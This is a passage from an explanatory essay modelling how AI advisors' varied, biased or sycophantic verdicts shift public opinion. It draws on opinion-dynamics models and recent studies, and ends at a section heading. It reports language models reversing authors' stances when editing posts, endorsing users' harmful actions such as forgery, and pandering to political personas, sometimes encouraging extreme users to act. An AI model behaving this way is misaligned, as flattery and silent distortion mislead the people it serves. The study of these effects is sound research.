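However, an advisor's random verdicts can shift the average opinion by the same amount as a fixed neutral point. In the working model, an advisor weight of 0.09, a peer weight of 0.81 and an average verdict of 0.8 give exactly the same shift of 0.14, even if the advisor draws each verdict at random. Random verdicts also add scatter to opinions, which a fixed neutral point does not.

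### How much bias editing adds

To find out whether real editing has such a bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to improve Twitter posts or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, while keeping the author's voice and meaning. Classifiers, programs that estimate which side a text is on, scored the originals and the new versions from 0 ("against") to 1 ("in favour"). Together, the classifiers identified the side correctly for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

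All the models showed biases. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, which is further reason to doubt that having several advisors to choose from would preserve variety.

A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). When asked directly about atheism, the models tended to write favourable statements, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it.

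Some edits reversed the author's position. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as in favour. It did the opposite to fewer than 1% of the posts in favour. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, reversed 19% of the posts against feminism and 1% of those in favour. Some of these reversals may come from missed sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about cracking ice and called climate change a hoax in a hashtag, and the edited version was a sincere appeal for climate action. The main estimates of bias exclude reversals because people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their views.

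Simulations on real social networks then used the measured biases. The main network had 81,306 Twitter users and about 1.8 million follower links. Each simulated user had a starting opinion and a level of stubbornness, and the AI edited every post by a selected group of users. Each simulation ran for 100 steps. When the posts were about abortion and 60% of users relied on the AI, the average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias. The shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, and was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

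Only the network and the editing biases in these simulations came from data. The researchers chose the levels of stubbornness themselves and assigned opinions at random, although real friends tend to agree with each other more than strangers do. Since amplification depends so much on stubbornness, the figure of 8.9 shows what is possible in the model and is not a forecast. The editor's bias can also change. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a bias in Grok, the chatbot on X, to a single instruction. Companies can also withdraw such tools, as LinkedIn did in 2026 when it dropped its feature for improving posts after more than two years.

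### When one source keeps its influence

Greater agreement would be less worrying if people were converging on the right answer. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when this happens in the DeGroot model. Each person starts with an independent estimate of a true value, and these estimates contain errors but are correct on average. A person's influence is the weight of their starting estimate in the final consensus.

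Golub and Jackson proved that a crowd's final estimate gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the crowd grows if, and only if, the influence of its most influential person shrinks to zero. If one person's influence stays at 20%, then 20% of that person's error remains in the final estimate, however many others join.

A small group that everybody listens to is enough to keep a crowd from the truth. Suppose the true value is 0, a few prominent people start at 1 and everyone else starts at 0. If all the others give the group at least a tenth of their weight, the others' opinions will be at 0.1 or higher after one round. The prominent people might later change their minds and lead everyone part of the way back, but if they have enough influence to do that, they also had enough to cause a lasting error.

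An advisor that everyone consults is like a prominent group with a single member. Suppose that at each step people give it 1% of their weight, and retraining on what people write moves it 4% of the way towards public opinion. Its influence on the final consensus is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, whether the society has a thousand people or a billion. If it never learns from the public, its influence is 100%, and if nobody is stubborn, everyone eventually adopts its position. Drawing a separate verdict for each person does not avoid this problem, because the average verdict still has 20% of the influence.

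The theorem assumes that nobody starts with a nearly perfect estimate. An advisor with much better judgement than the public could improve the consensus by dominating it. Whether moral questions have true answers is also disputed. If they do not, the advisor influences the consensus just as much, but there is no true value for the consensus to stray from.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the DeGroot model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. The AI learns from public opinion and feeds a summary back to everyone. In their main example, a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves, which gives the majority's errors too much influence. People still reach a consensus, but an AI that updates quickly keeps feeding the distortion back to them. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that above a certain speed of updating, almost no choice of training weights reliably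 improves the consensus across the range of societies they considered. With slower updating, some choices do. Using a different AI for each topic, trained on the people who know most about it, always improved on having no AI. Replacing these systems with one global AI made the consensus worse on at least one topic.

### An analysis with simulated users

In March 2026 the Financial Times published an attempt to estimate how today's chatbots affect political opinion. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the journalist John Burn-Murdoch used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans, to argue that AI may have the opposite effect to social media, which he considers polarizing.

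James Rosen-Birch described and criticized the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models simulate users, and assigned half of them beliefs based on the survey. The simulated users discussed political subjects with leading chatbots. He then calculated each user's new position by giving 80% of the weight to the original position and 20% to the chatbot's response.

According to passages quoted in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the political blog From Arse to Elbow, every chatbot drew users away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved them towards the centre-right on average, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. The passages also report that the chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

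Rosen-Birch's main objection was to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch had justified it with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and its results do not support a general shift of 20%. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that some of those chatbots were also specially trained to persuade, which made them up to 51% more convincing. Rosen-Birch also doubted that a language model playing a user changes its position as a person would, and pointed out that the analysis ignored chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

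Averaging an extreme position with a milder response always gives a less extreme position, so moderation is hard to avoid. The calculation is the same as the working model with an advisor weight of 0.2 and no peers. With those numbers, even a coin-tossing advisor reduces the spread of the two groups in the earlier example by a fifth. The chatbots' responses are more informative. They did not simply echo the simulated users, and different companies' chatbots leaned in different directions.

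From Arse to Elbow questioned where the analysis had put the political centre, since the survey data emphasised differences between Democrats and Republicans and the far left of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. It also observed that opinions remained divided after the chatbots' influence, with no single peak in the middle. This too follows from the averaging. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the same response, camps at 0.25 and 0.75 remain separate, 0.4 apart instead of 0.5. If conservatives mostly used Grok and liberals mostly used ChatGPT, the gap would shrink even less.

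## The view that inconsistent verdicts divide people

An advisor that gives random verdicts can narrow differences of opinion because its verdicts don't depend on what each person already thinks. Those who expect division doubt that verdicts would be so independent of people's views. The advisor may lean towards whatever the asker seems to believe. People may also ask again when they dislike an answer, or disregard answers too far from their own view. An advisor whose verdicts split evenly across the population could then still confirm most people's existing views.

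### Disagreement without camps

Opposite verdicts alone do not divide people into camps. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example, at 0.25 and 0.75, are political parties. If the advisor has a weight of 0.5 and decides each verdict by a fair coin toss, the variance in opinion rises by a quarter, but the gap between the parties' average opinions shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Party membership accounts for all of the variance before the advice and 20% of it afterwards. People disagree more overall, but much of the new disagreement is between members of the same party.

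This objection defeats any argument for polarization that relies on random verdicts alone. To polarize people, the verdicts have to differ systematically between different kinds of people. Verdicts that vary by party or religion can divide people into opposing groups, but verdicts that vary only with each person's view of the question at hand may just harden existing differences.

### Mirroring

The simple picture of mirroring given earlier considered only which side the asker was on. An advisor's answer can also follow how strongly the asker feels. Suppose that someone with a starting opinion s gets the graded answer

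0.5 + κ · (s − 0.5).

At κ = 0 everyone gets a neutral 0.5, at κ = 1 the answer equals the asker's own opinion, and above 1 it exaggerates that opinion. With no peers, the new opinion is (1 − α) · s plus α times this answer. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

new distance from the middle = (1 − α + ακ) · old distance.

| Mirroring (κ) | Distance multiplied by, at α = 0.2 | Where groups at 0.25 and 0.75 end up |
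|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.275 and 0.725 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.225 and 0.775 |

An advisor that matches its users' opinions therefore preserves the spread of opinion, which a neutral advisor would have narrowed. It widens the spread only if it exaggerates those opinions. If each conversation starts from the opinion the last one produced, an advisor with κ = 1.5 moves the two groups to 0.17 and 0.83 after three conversations.

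Yes-or-no verdicts easily exaggerate people's opinions because they can't express anything in between. On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), someone at 0.75 gets an average verdict equal to their own opinion if the advisor says "right" to them 75% of the time. If it says "right" more often than that, it pushes them towards 1 on average. For a mild supporter at 0.6, the threshold is only 60%, so a modest tendency to agree with people is enough to drive those just either side of the middle apart.

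Talking with friends can magnify the effect. If people talk only to members of their own group, a peer weight of 0.5 doubles the change, so the increase in the last row of the table is 20% instead of 10%. If their friends come equally from both groups, conversation outweighs the exaggeration and the gap shrinks by 40%.

Graded mirroring stretches every distance between opinions by the same factor, so party membership explains the same share of the variance as before. Existing camps move further apart, but no new ones form. But if the advisor responded to a person's identity instead of their opinion, a liberal who held the usual conservative view on some question would hear the usual liberal answer and move towards the party line. Over many questions, opinions would match party membership more closely.

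Chatbots respond to a user's identity. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich told the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it to describe politicians and news outlets. The descriptions were generally more positive when the subject's politics matched the user's. One description of Donald Trump written for a Democrat mentioned his two impeachments, while one written for a Republican left them out. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that even minimal demographic information made a model substantially more open to the user's opinions in a debate.

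This can happen even when users don't state their politics. In the audit *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with various political personas and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They expressed different confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on the persona. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to take real-world action on their views.

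The audit is good evidence that κ is above 0, but polarization in the model requires κ above 1. A chatbot can move towards an extreme user and still give a milder answer than the user would. At κ = 0.5, for example, a user at 0.95 hears an answer at 0.725. This may be why the Financial Times analysis found moderation. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, that held even when the chatbots knew the users' leanings. Both studies used simulated users, so neither measured what happens to people's opinions.

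### How often chatbots take the user's side

In personal conflicts, the bias towards the user is large. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisors and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also selected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of them, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including lying about having sent documents and forging a supervisor's signature.

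Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such support. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

Participants who got support were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by half a point in the real conflicts. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had met disapproval. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not measurably weaken its effect.

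The experiments did not include neutral advice because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap therefore combines the effects of support and disapproval, as in the trolley experiment. It shows that people react strongly to which verdict they get, but not that sycophantic advice makes them more self-righteous than no advice would.

The division here is also between individuals. If a husband and wife each describe their quarrel to the advisor from their own point of view, the advisor may tell each of them that they are right. They then have less reason to make up, but the country is no more divided into camps than before.

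Participants trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues concluded that companies have little incentive to make their models less sycophantic.

### When pleasing advice polarizes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model the consequences of an AI's incentive to please its user. The AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects how well the user will fare. Its objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, which gives it a reason to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

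Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence supports an answer of 0.5 and the tilt is 0.1. A user who hopes for "right" gets 0.6, and one who hopes for "wrong" gets 0.4. If both believe the answers they get, they end up 0.2 apart, even though the evidence was the same. If both expect the tilt, they can correct for it and reach 0.5.

In the model, polarization and radicalization come from users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please and mistake its agreement for information. Sophisticated users filter out the political slant, but they still learn less than they would from a candid advisor, because an AI that aims to please makes its answers depend less on the facts. If it gives the same comforting answer in two different situations, users who correct for the slant still cannot tell which situation is real. Greater sophistication helps people interpret the AI's messages, but it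 can also make those messages worse. Users who know more to begin with get advice that is less tilted.

Contrary to the usual idea of an echo chamber, the distortion in the model is smaller when a person's beliefs match their political preferences, and matters most when the two diverge. A partisan who wants a policy to work is at more risk if they doubt that it does than if they are sure. People with moral dilemmas often have this kind of doubt, like someone who would rather skip a relative's funeral but suspects that this would be wrong. However, the model concerns facts, so applying it to moral verdicts requires assuming that people can learn something about right and wrong from the advisor.

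Awareness may not protect people as well as this suggests. Chandra and colleagues argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) that such chatbots can lead even perfectly rational users into delusion.

### An experiment that found convergence

The most direct test of whether sycophantic advice divides people found that it brought their decisions closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. One was how much money to send to a stranger, and another was how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without advice or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

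The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77% of its considerations supported the initial leaning, and the gap was almost the same as without a chat.

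If we use the gap between the two groups to measure distance from the middle, the ordinary chatbot multiplied that distance by about 0.79 and the more sycophantic one by 0.97. Both figures are below 1, so neither version exaggerated people's views enough to divide them. But the higher figure for the more sycophantic version shows that sycophancy does push toward division.

Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The gap probably narrowed because even a sycophantic advisor gives some information. More than a third of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the participant's own view, and the chats made participants more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others. This fits the idea, which Egorov and Sonin share, that people who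 know about an advisor's slant can correct for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not do. That comparison is needed to tell whether an advisor polarizes people. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks were mostly about sharing money, cooperating with strangers and supporting public policies, where people have less pride at stake than they do just after a quarrel with a sister. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in matters tied to identity. They cite a study by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarized political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

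Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models. The ordinary version of the chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about three quarters of them. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but there had been no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer support to disapproval, since people may like about as much agreement as current advisors give and find more excessive.

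### Asking again until the answer pleases

Users can also sort themselves by opening a new conversation and asking again when they dislike a verdict. This works only if the advisor gives different answers to the same question.

Let q be the chance that any one verdict agrees with the user, and r the chance that the user asks again after an unwelcome one. The final verdict can agree in two ways. Either the first verdict agrees, which has probability q, or it does not and the user tries again, which has probability (1 − q) · r and puts them back where they started. If A is the chance that the final verdict agrees, then A = q + (1 − q) · r · A, and so

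A = q / [1 − r(1 − q)].

| Chance that one verdict agrees (q) | Never retries | Retries half the time | Retries nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 53% |

With a fair coin and r = 0.5, the final verdict agrees with the user two times in three, even though users ask only 1.33 times on average. An audit of the advisor would not detect this, because every answer is still a fair toss and the company's records would show an even split.

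Whether retrying divides people depends on how often they do it and how strong their opinions are. Suppose the advisor is equally likely to give either verdict. Someone whose opinion is at 0.75 must then retry two thirds of unwelcome answers for the final verdict to agree with them 75% of the time. If they retry less often, the advisor still draws them towards the middle on average. For someone at 0.6, the threshold is one third.

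The formula probably overstates the effect. It assumes that people forget the answers they reject, but they have read the arguments and may remember them. It also assumes that the verdict in each new conversation is independent of earlier ones. An advisor that remembers earlier conversations might repeat its verdict or, if it is sycophantic, switch to the one the user wants.

People can also switch to a different advisor. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which people chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Politics predicted people's choices even when they were paid for accurate answers, and 71% went back to a model they had preferred before.

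Such choices may gradually change the advisors themselves, since companies train models on feedback from users. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one model and 90% from Republicans for the other. They asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two models answered 12% to 41% of the questions differently, depending on the type of model, and on average the differences followed party lines. The 90% figure was deliberately extreme and does not estimate how divided today's users are. In a smaller test, training both models on feedback from the whole population cut their disagreement from 32% of questions to 4%.

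Whether people retry a question or switch advisors matters for the objection about camps. Someone who retries a question about forgiving an unfaithful husband wants a particular answer to that one question, and their party may have little to do with which answer they want. But a person who switches to an advisor for its politics also gets its verdicts on everything else, including questions on which they had no opinion.

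### Ignoring verdicts that are too far away

People may instead accept any verdict except one that is too far from their own view, which they ignore. This assumption, called *bounded confidence*, comes from models that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, and independently Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, proposed around 2000, according to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026). In these models, people influence each other only if the difference between their opinions is within a set limit. When the limit is low, several separate clusters of opinion remain, according to *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026).

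Suppose people ignore any verdict more than 0.5 away from their own opinion, and the advisor chooses each verdict by tossing a fair coin. Someone at 0.6 is 0.4 away from "right" (1) and 0.6 away from "wrong" (0), so they respond only to "right" verdicts and can only move up. Someone at 0.4 can only move down. If each consultation starts from the opinion left by the last one and the advisor weight is 0.1, ten verdicts of each kind move these two people to 0.86 and 0.14. With more consultations they approach 1 and 0, even though the advisor favours neither side.

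The effect is smaller if people stay attached to their starting opinions, as in the working model. After one round of advice at the same weight, the average gap between the groups that started at 0.25 and 0.75 grows from 0.5 to 0.525. Without the limit, the same coin tosses would have narrowed the gap to 0.45.

A more tolerant public can also split. If the limit is 0.7, people between 0.3 and 0.7 listen to both verdicts. But when opinions carry over between consultations, five "right" verdicts in a row move someone from 0.5 to just above 0.7, and they then ignore "wrong" verdicts. Luck decides which end these people move toward, so the objection about camps holds for them. The distribution of their opinions would have two humps, but party would not predict who is in which. People who start clearly on one side stay there, so if their starting opinions follow party lines, the two humps will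 too.

All of this depends on the advisor giving all-or-nothing verdicts. In the first example, an answer of 0.5 would be close enough to everyone's opinion to pull them all towards the middle.

In experiments, people have changed their opinions after talking to chatbots that disagreed with them, contrary to strict bounded confidence. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot that opposed their view changed their opinions more than those who talked to the other two kinds of chatbot. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot, because they considered chatbots less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation about basic income also changed attitudes with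 arguments against each person's view. Participants in these studies had agreed to take part, though, and people at home can easily end a conversation with a chatbot that disagrees with them.

### When a strong message preserves differences

Models of culture extend the idea of bounded confidence. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model, each person has a list of features, such as language and religion, and each feature has one of several possible values, called traits. Neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree. When they do, one copies a trait from the other. People with no traits in common therefore never influence each other.

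A message broadcast to everyone can help such a society stay diverse, though one might expect it to make the society more uniform. In *Effects of global information feedback on diversity* (2001), Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro found that more cultural diversity survived when they told everyone which traits were most common in the whole society, as mass media might.

In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (2005), González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci simulated 2,500 people with ten features and 35 possible traits for each feature. Without any message, everyone ended up with the same culture. With a weak message, everyone adopted the culture it promoted. With a strong message, which people attended to instead of their neighbours more than about 5% of the time, many different cultures survived. A follow-up, *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects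 in Cultural Dynamics* (2007), confirmed that weak media made the simulated society more uniform and only strong media made it more diverse.

In *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, Peres and Fontanari (2011) traced the puzzle to the people who have nothing in common with the message. If each person has F features with n possible traits each, these people initially make up (1 − 1/n)^F of the population, which is 33% with five features and five traits, and 75% in the 2005 simulation. The message cannot influence them directly, so they can adopt its traits only through neighbours who have become similar to both them and the message. A stronger message leaves less time for neighbours to talk.

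An advisor might have a similar effect if people consulted it instead of their friends. The result would be one large group and some very small ones, rather than two hostile camps. In Peres and Fontanari's simulations, the largest group always shared the message's culture and outnumbered all the others combined, and the other groups averaged about three members. An inconsistent advisor would also leave fewer people permanently beyond its influence, because someone who shares nothing with one of its answers may share something with the next.

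## The view that varied verdicts protect moral disagreement

An advisor's inconsistency may also do some good. People disagree about many moral questions for serious reasons, and an advisor that gave everyone the same answer could gradually reduce that disagreement. On this view, it is better for some people to hear "right" and others "wrong" on a contested question than for everyone to hear whichever answer one company's model happens to give.

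### Shared algorithms and shared mistakes

The argument starts from *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one pest can destroy a whole harvest if every field grows the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm doesn't fail. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining applicant on its ranking. A firm can rank applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm may do best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms made their own rankings. If the firms share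 a ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's runner-up, whereas making its own ranking would give it a fresh judgement of who is best among those left.

The result depends on the fact that two firms cannot hire the same applicant. Moral verdicts are not scarce in this way, since any number of people can be told to forgive. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

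A second kind of harm, closer to moral advice, is *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three fail only 0.1% of people. If they make identical mistakes, all three fail the same 10%, and the ratio is 100. In tests on three datasets, training the systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted the model to each task.

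If one advisor condemns a person's way of life, every other advisor trained on similar text might condemn it too. An inconsistent advisor would side with that person at least some of the time.

However, varied verdicts do not reduce the average number of mistakes. Suppose an advisor has a 20% chance of being wrong about a question that a million people ask. If it draws a separate answer for each person, it misleads about 200,000 of them. If it draws one answer for everyone, it has a 20% chance of misleading all million, which also averages 200,000. Separate draws are better only if misleading everyone is more than five times as bad as misleading a fifth of the public. It could be, because when only a fifth are misled, the others can point out the mistake.

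*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the critics have overstated the problem, partly because one system can pool the information that many separate systems would have used. In its simulations with 1,000 job applicants, firms with separate rankings hired better people than firms that shared one ordinary ranking, but firms that shared an average of all the separate rankings did best. An advisor that reaches the right answer in 80% of independent attempts could likewise make a hundred attempts and give everyone the majority answer, which would almost certainly be right. Giving each person a single attempt wastes the information in the other attempts. But on a question where most attempts go wrong, pooling would give everyone the wrong answer.

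Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection to monoculture more compelling, that it discourages exploration. They modelled people who take turns choosing between two options of unknown quality and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may abandon it and never discover their mistake. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to misjudge which option is better if everyone shares one record than if separate groups each keep their own.

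This argument doesn't depend on scarcity, so it applies to moral advice more easily than the hiring model does. If an advisor always tells people to keep quiet about an old family wrong, few will find out what happens when someone speaks up. But to learn from varied advice, people would have to see how other people's choices turned out and agree on what counts as a good outcome. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that small amounts of randomness, or differences in what people want, can provide enough exploration. An advisor could therefore give the same answer most of the time, and people could still discover how the alternatives turn out.

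### Matching the spread of public opinion

An advisor that varies its verdicts needs some rule for how often to give each one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined one such rule, *distributional pluralism*. A model satisfies it if the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule as

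P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the frequency of that answer among people in the reference group g. If 70% of the group call an act right, the model does so 70% of the time. When opinions are simply yes or no, this makes the average verdict equal to the average starting opinion, so the advisor leaves the average where it was.

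The further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to work against this. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's before and after such training, using a distance that is 0 when both give each answer at the same rate. For Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26. Nearly all the other models they tested also moved further from people's answers, though these models date from 2024 or earlier.

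The choice of which population's opinions the advisor matches can change opinion. Suppose that 90% of people in one country and 30% in another, equally large country approve of an act. An advisor that matches the two countries combined gives the verdict "right" 60% of the time in both. With an advisor weight of 0.1 and a peer weight of 0.5, and with people talking only to their compatriots, approval falls to 84% in the first country and rises to 36% in the second. The overall average stays the same, but the difference between the countries shrinks by a fifth. Matching each country separately would avoid this, but the same problem arises for regions, religions and generations within each country.

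Sorensen and colleagues also note that a model that matches a population repeats its common opinions even when they are harmful, and that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people give each answer. They proposed distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey before running it. For advice, they favoured responses that cover the whole range of reasonable views, and cited the trolley experiment as an example of inconsistent advice affecting people's judgement. Using distributional pluralism to justify varied moral verdicts therefore goes well beyond its original purpose.

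### Copying other people and hearing random verdicts

Whether varied verdicts preserve disagreement also depends on what people do with them over time. In the *voter model*, each person holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies someone else at random. A finite population always ends up unanimous, and it stays that way because nobody still holds the other opinion.

Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, studied a similar process to explain why ants with two identical food sources crowd around one and later switch to the other, much as people choosing between restaurants do. In his model, ants recruit one another but also sometimes change food source independently. Physicists call this the *noisy voter model*.

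An advisor's random verdicts can play the part of the independent changes. Suppose that each of N people copies a randomly chosen person at rate h and adopts a fresh verdict at rate c, and that each verdict is "right" with probability p. When k people are in favour, the number in favour rises by one at the rate

(N − k) · (cp + h·k/N)

and falls by one at the rate

k · (c(1 − p) + h·(N − k)/N).

These are the rates in the online explainer *Kirman's ant colony model*, with the copying rate divided by N so that each person copies equally often whatever the population size.

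Copying adds h·k(N − k)/N to both rates, so on average only the verdicts move opinion. If x is the share in favour, its expected value changes at the rate c(p − x), which is zero only when x equals p. The long-run average is therefore p, whatever the public first thought.

Over a long period, the share in favour follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters

a = cpN/h and b = c(1 − p)N/h.

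If both parameters are above 1, the curve has a single hump. If both are below 1, it is highest at the two ends, so the population is usually close to unanimous and occasionally swings from one side to the other. *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) notes that the curve is flat when both equal 1.

With a million people, h = 1, c = 0.01 and p = 0.7, the parameters a and b are 7,000 and 3,000. The mean is 0.7, and the standard deviation, √[p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1)], is about 0.005. The share in favour stays between 69% and 71% about 95% of the time, even though people copy each other a hundred times as often as they adopt a verdict.

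Large populations need very little randomness to avoid consensus. If random choices are evenly split in a population of N people, *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) puts the threshold at 2/(N + 2) of all opinion updates, or about two in a million for a population of a million. Small groups need more. If fifty people copy only one another, the same rates give parameters of 0.35 and 0.15, and at least nine in ten of them agree about two thirds of the time. A country could therefore stay divided while many of its close-knit congregations and clubs were nearly unanimous.

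The model has some empirical support. According to *Anomalous diffusion in nonlinear transformations of the noisy voter model* (2020), election results, religious adherence and census data seem to follow Beta distributions. Other processes can produce the same curves, so this is weak evidence that people copy each other as the model assumes. The narrow hump can also appear when each person can copy only some of the others. Pymar and Rivera (2021), in *On the stationary distribution of the noisy voter model*, proved that on a range of networks, under suitable conditions, the share in favour approaches a bell curve as the population grows.

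A bigger problem for the argument is that the advisor moves public opinion within a few years, while the consensus it prevents was very far off. Suppose the rates are per week, so people copy someone about once a week and adopt a new verdict about once every two years. Without an advisor, an evenly split population of a million would take about 0.69 · N/h weeks on average to become unanimous, or roughly 13,000 years, though this would be considerably shorter if a few people were widely copied. With the advisor, half the gap between public opinion and p disappears in 69 weeks.

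Varied verdicts look better when the alternative is an advisor that tells everyone the same thing. If 70% of the public approve of an act and the advisor always says "right", the 30% who disapprove shrink to 15% after 69 weeks and to 7.5% after another 69. If the advisor instead says "right" 70% of the time, the minority stays at about 30%. Varied verdicts therefore mainly prevent a loss of disagreement that the advisor itself would cause.

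This protection requires someone to keep p at a suitable value. If a company sets p at 70% from an old survey and public approval later rises to 90% for good reasons, the advisor pulls opinion back towards 70%. If the company continually updates p to match current opinion, hearing a verdict has the same effect as copying a random person. The model then becomes the original voter model again, and nothing prevents an eventual consensus.

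### Attachment to starting opinions

The noisy voter model also leaves out people's attachment to the opinions they started with. In the model, someone who adopts a verdict or copies a friend keeps no trace of what they thought before, which is why the public's original view has no effect on the long-run average. Suppose instead that people also return to their starting opinions at rate r. If s̄ is the share who were originally in favour, the long-run average becomes

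(cp + r·s̄) / (c + r).

With p = 0.7 and 40% originally in favour, the average settles at 55% if people return to their starting opinions as often as they adopt verdicts, and at 43% if they return nine times as often. The working model gives the same averages when its weights are proportional to these rates.

People who keep returning to different starting opinions also prevent consensus, even without the advisor's help. A weaker attachment to an opinion may not be enough to prevent it. In the *Partisan Voter Model* (2023), each person has a lasting preference for one side, but the population can still reach a state it never leaves. Adding random changes of opinion removes such states.

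### Slightly random bots in human groups

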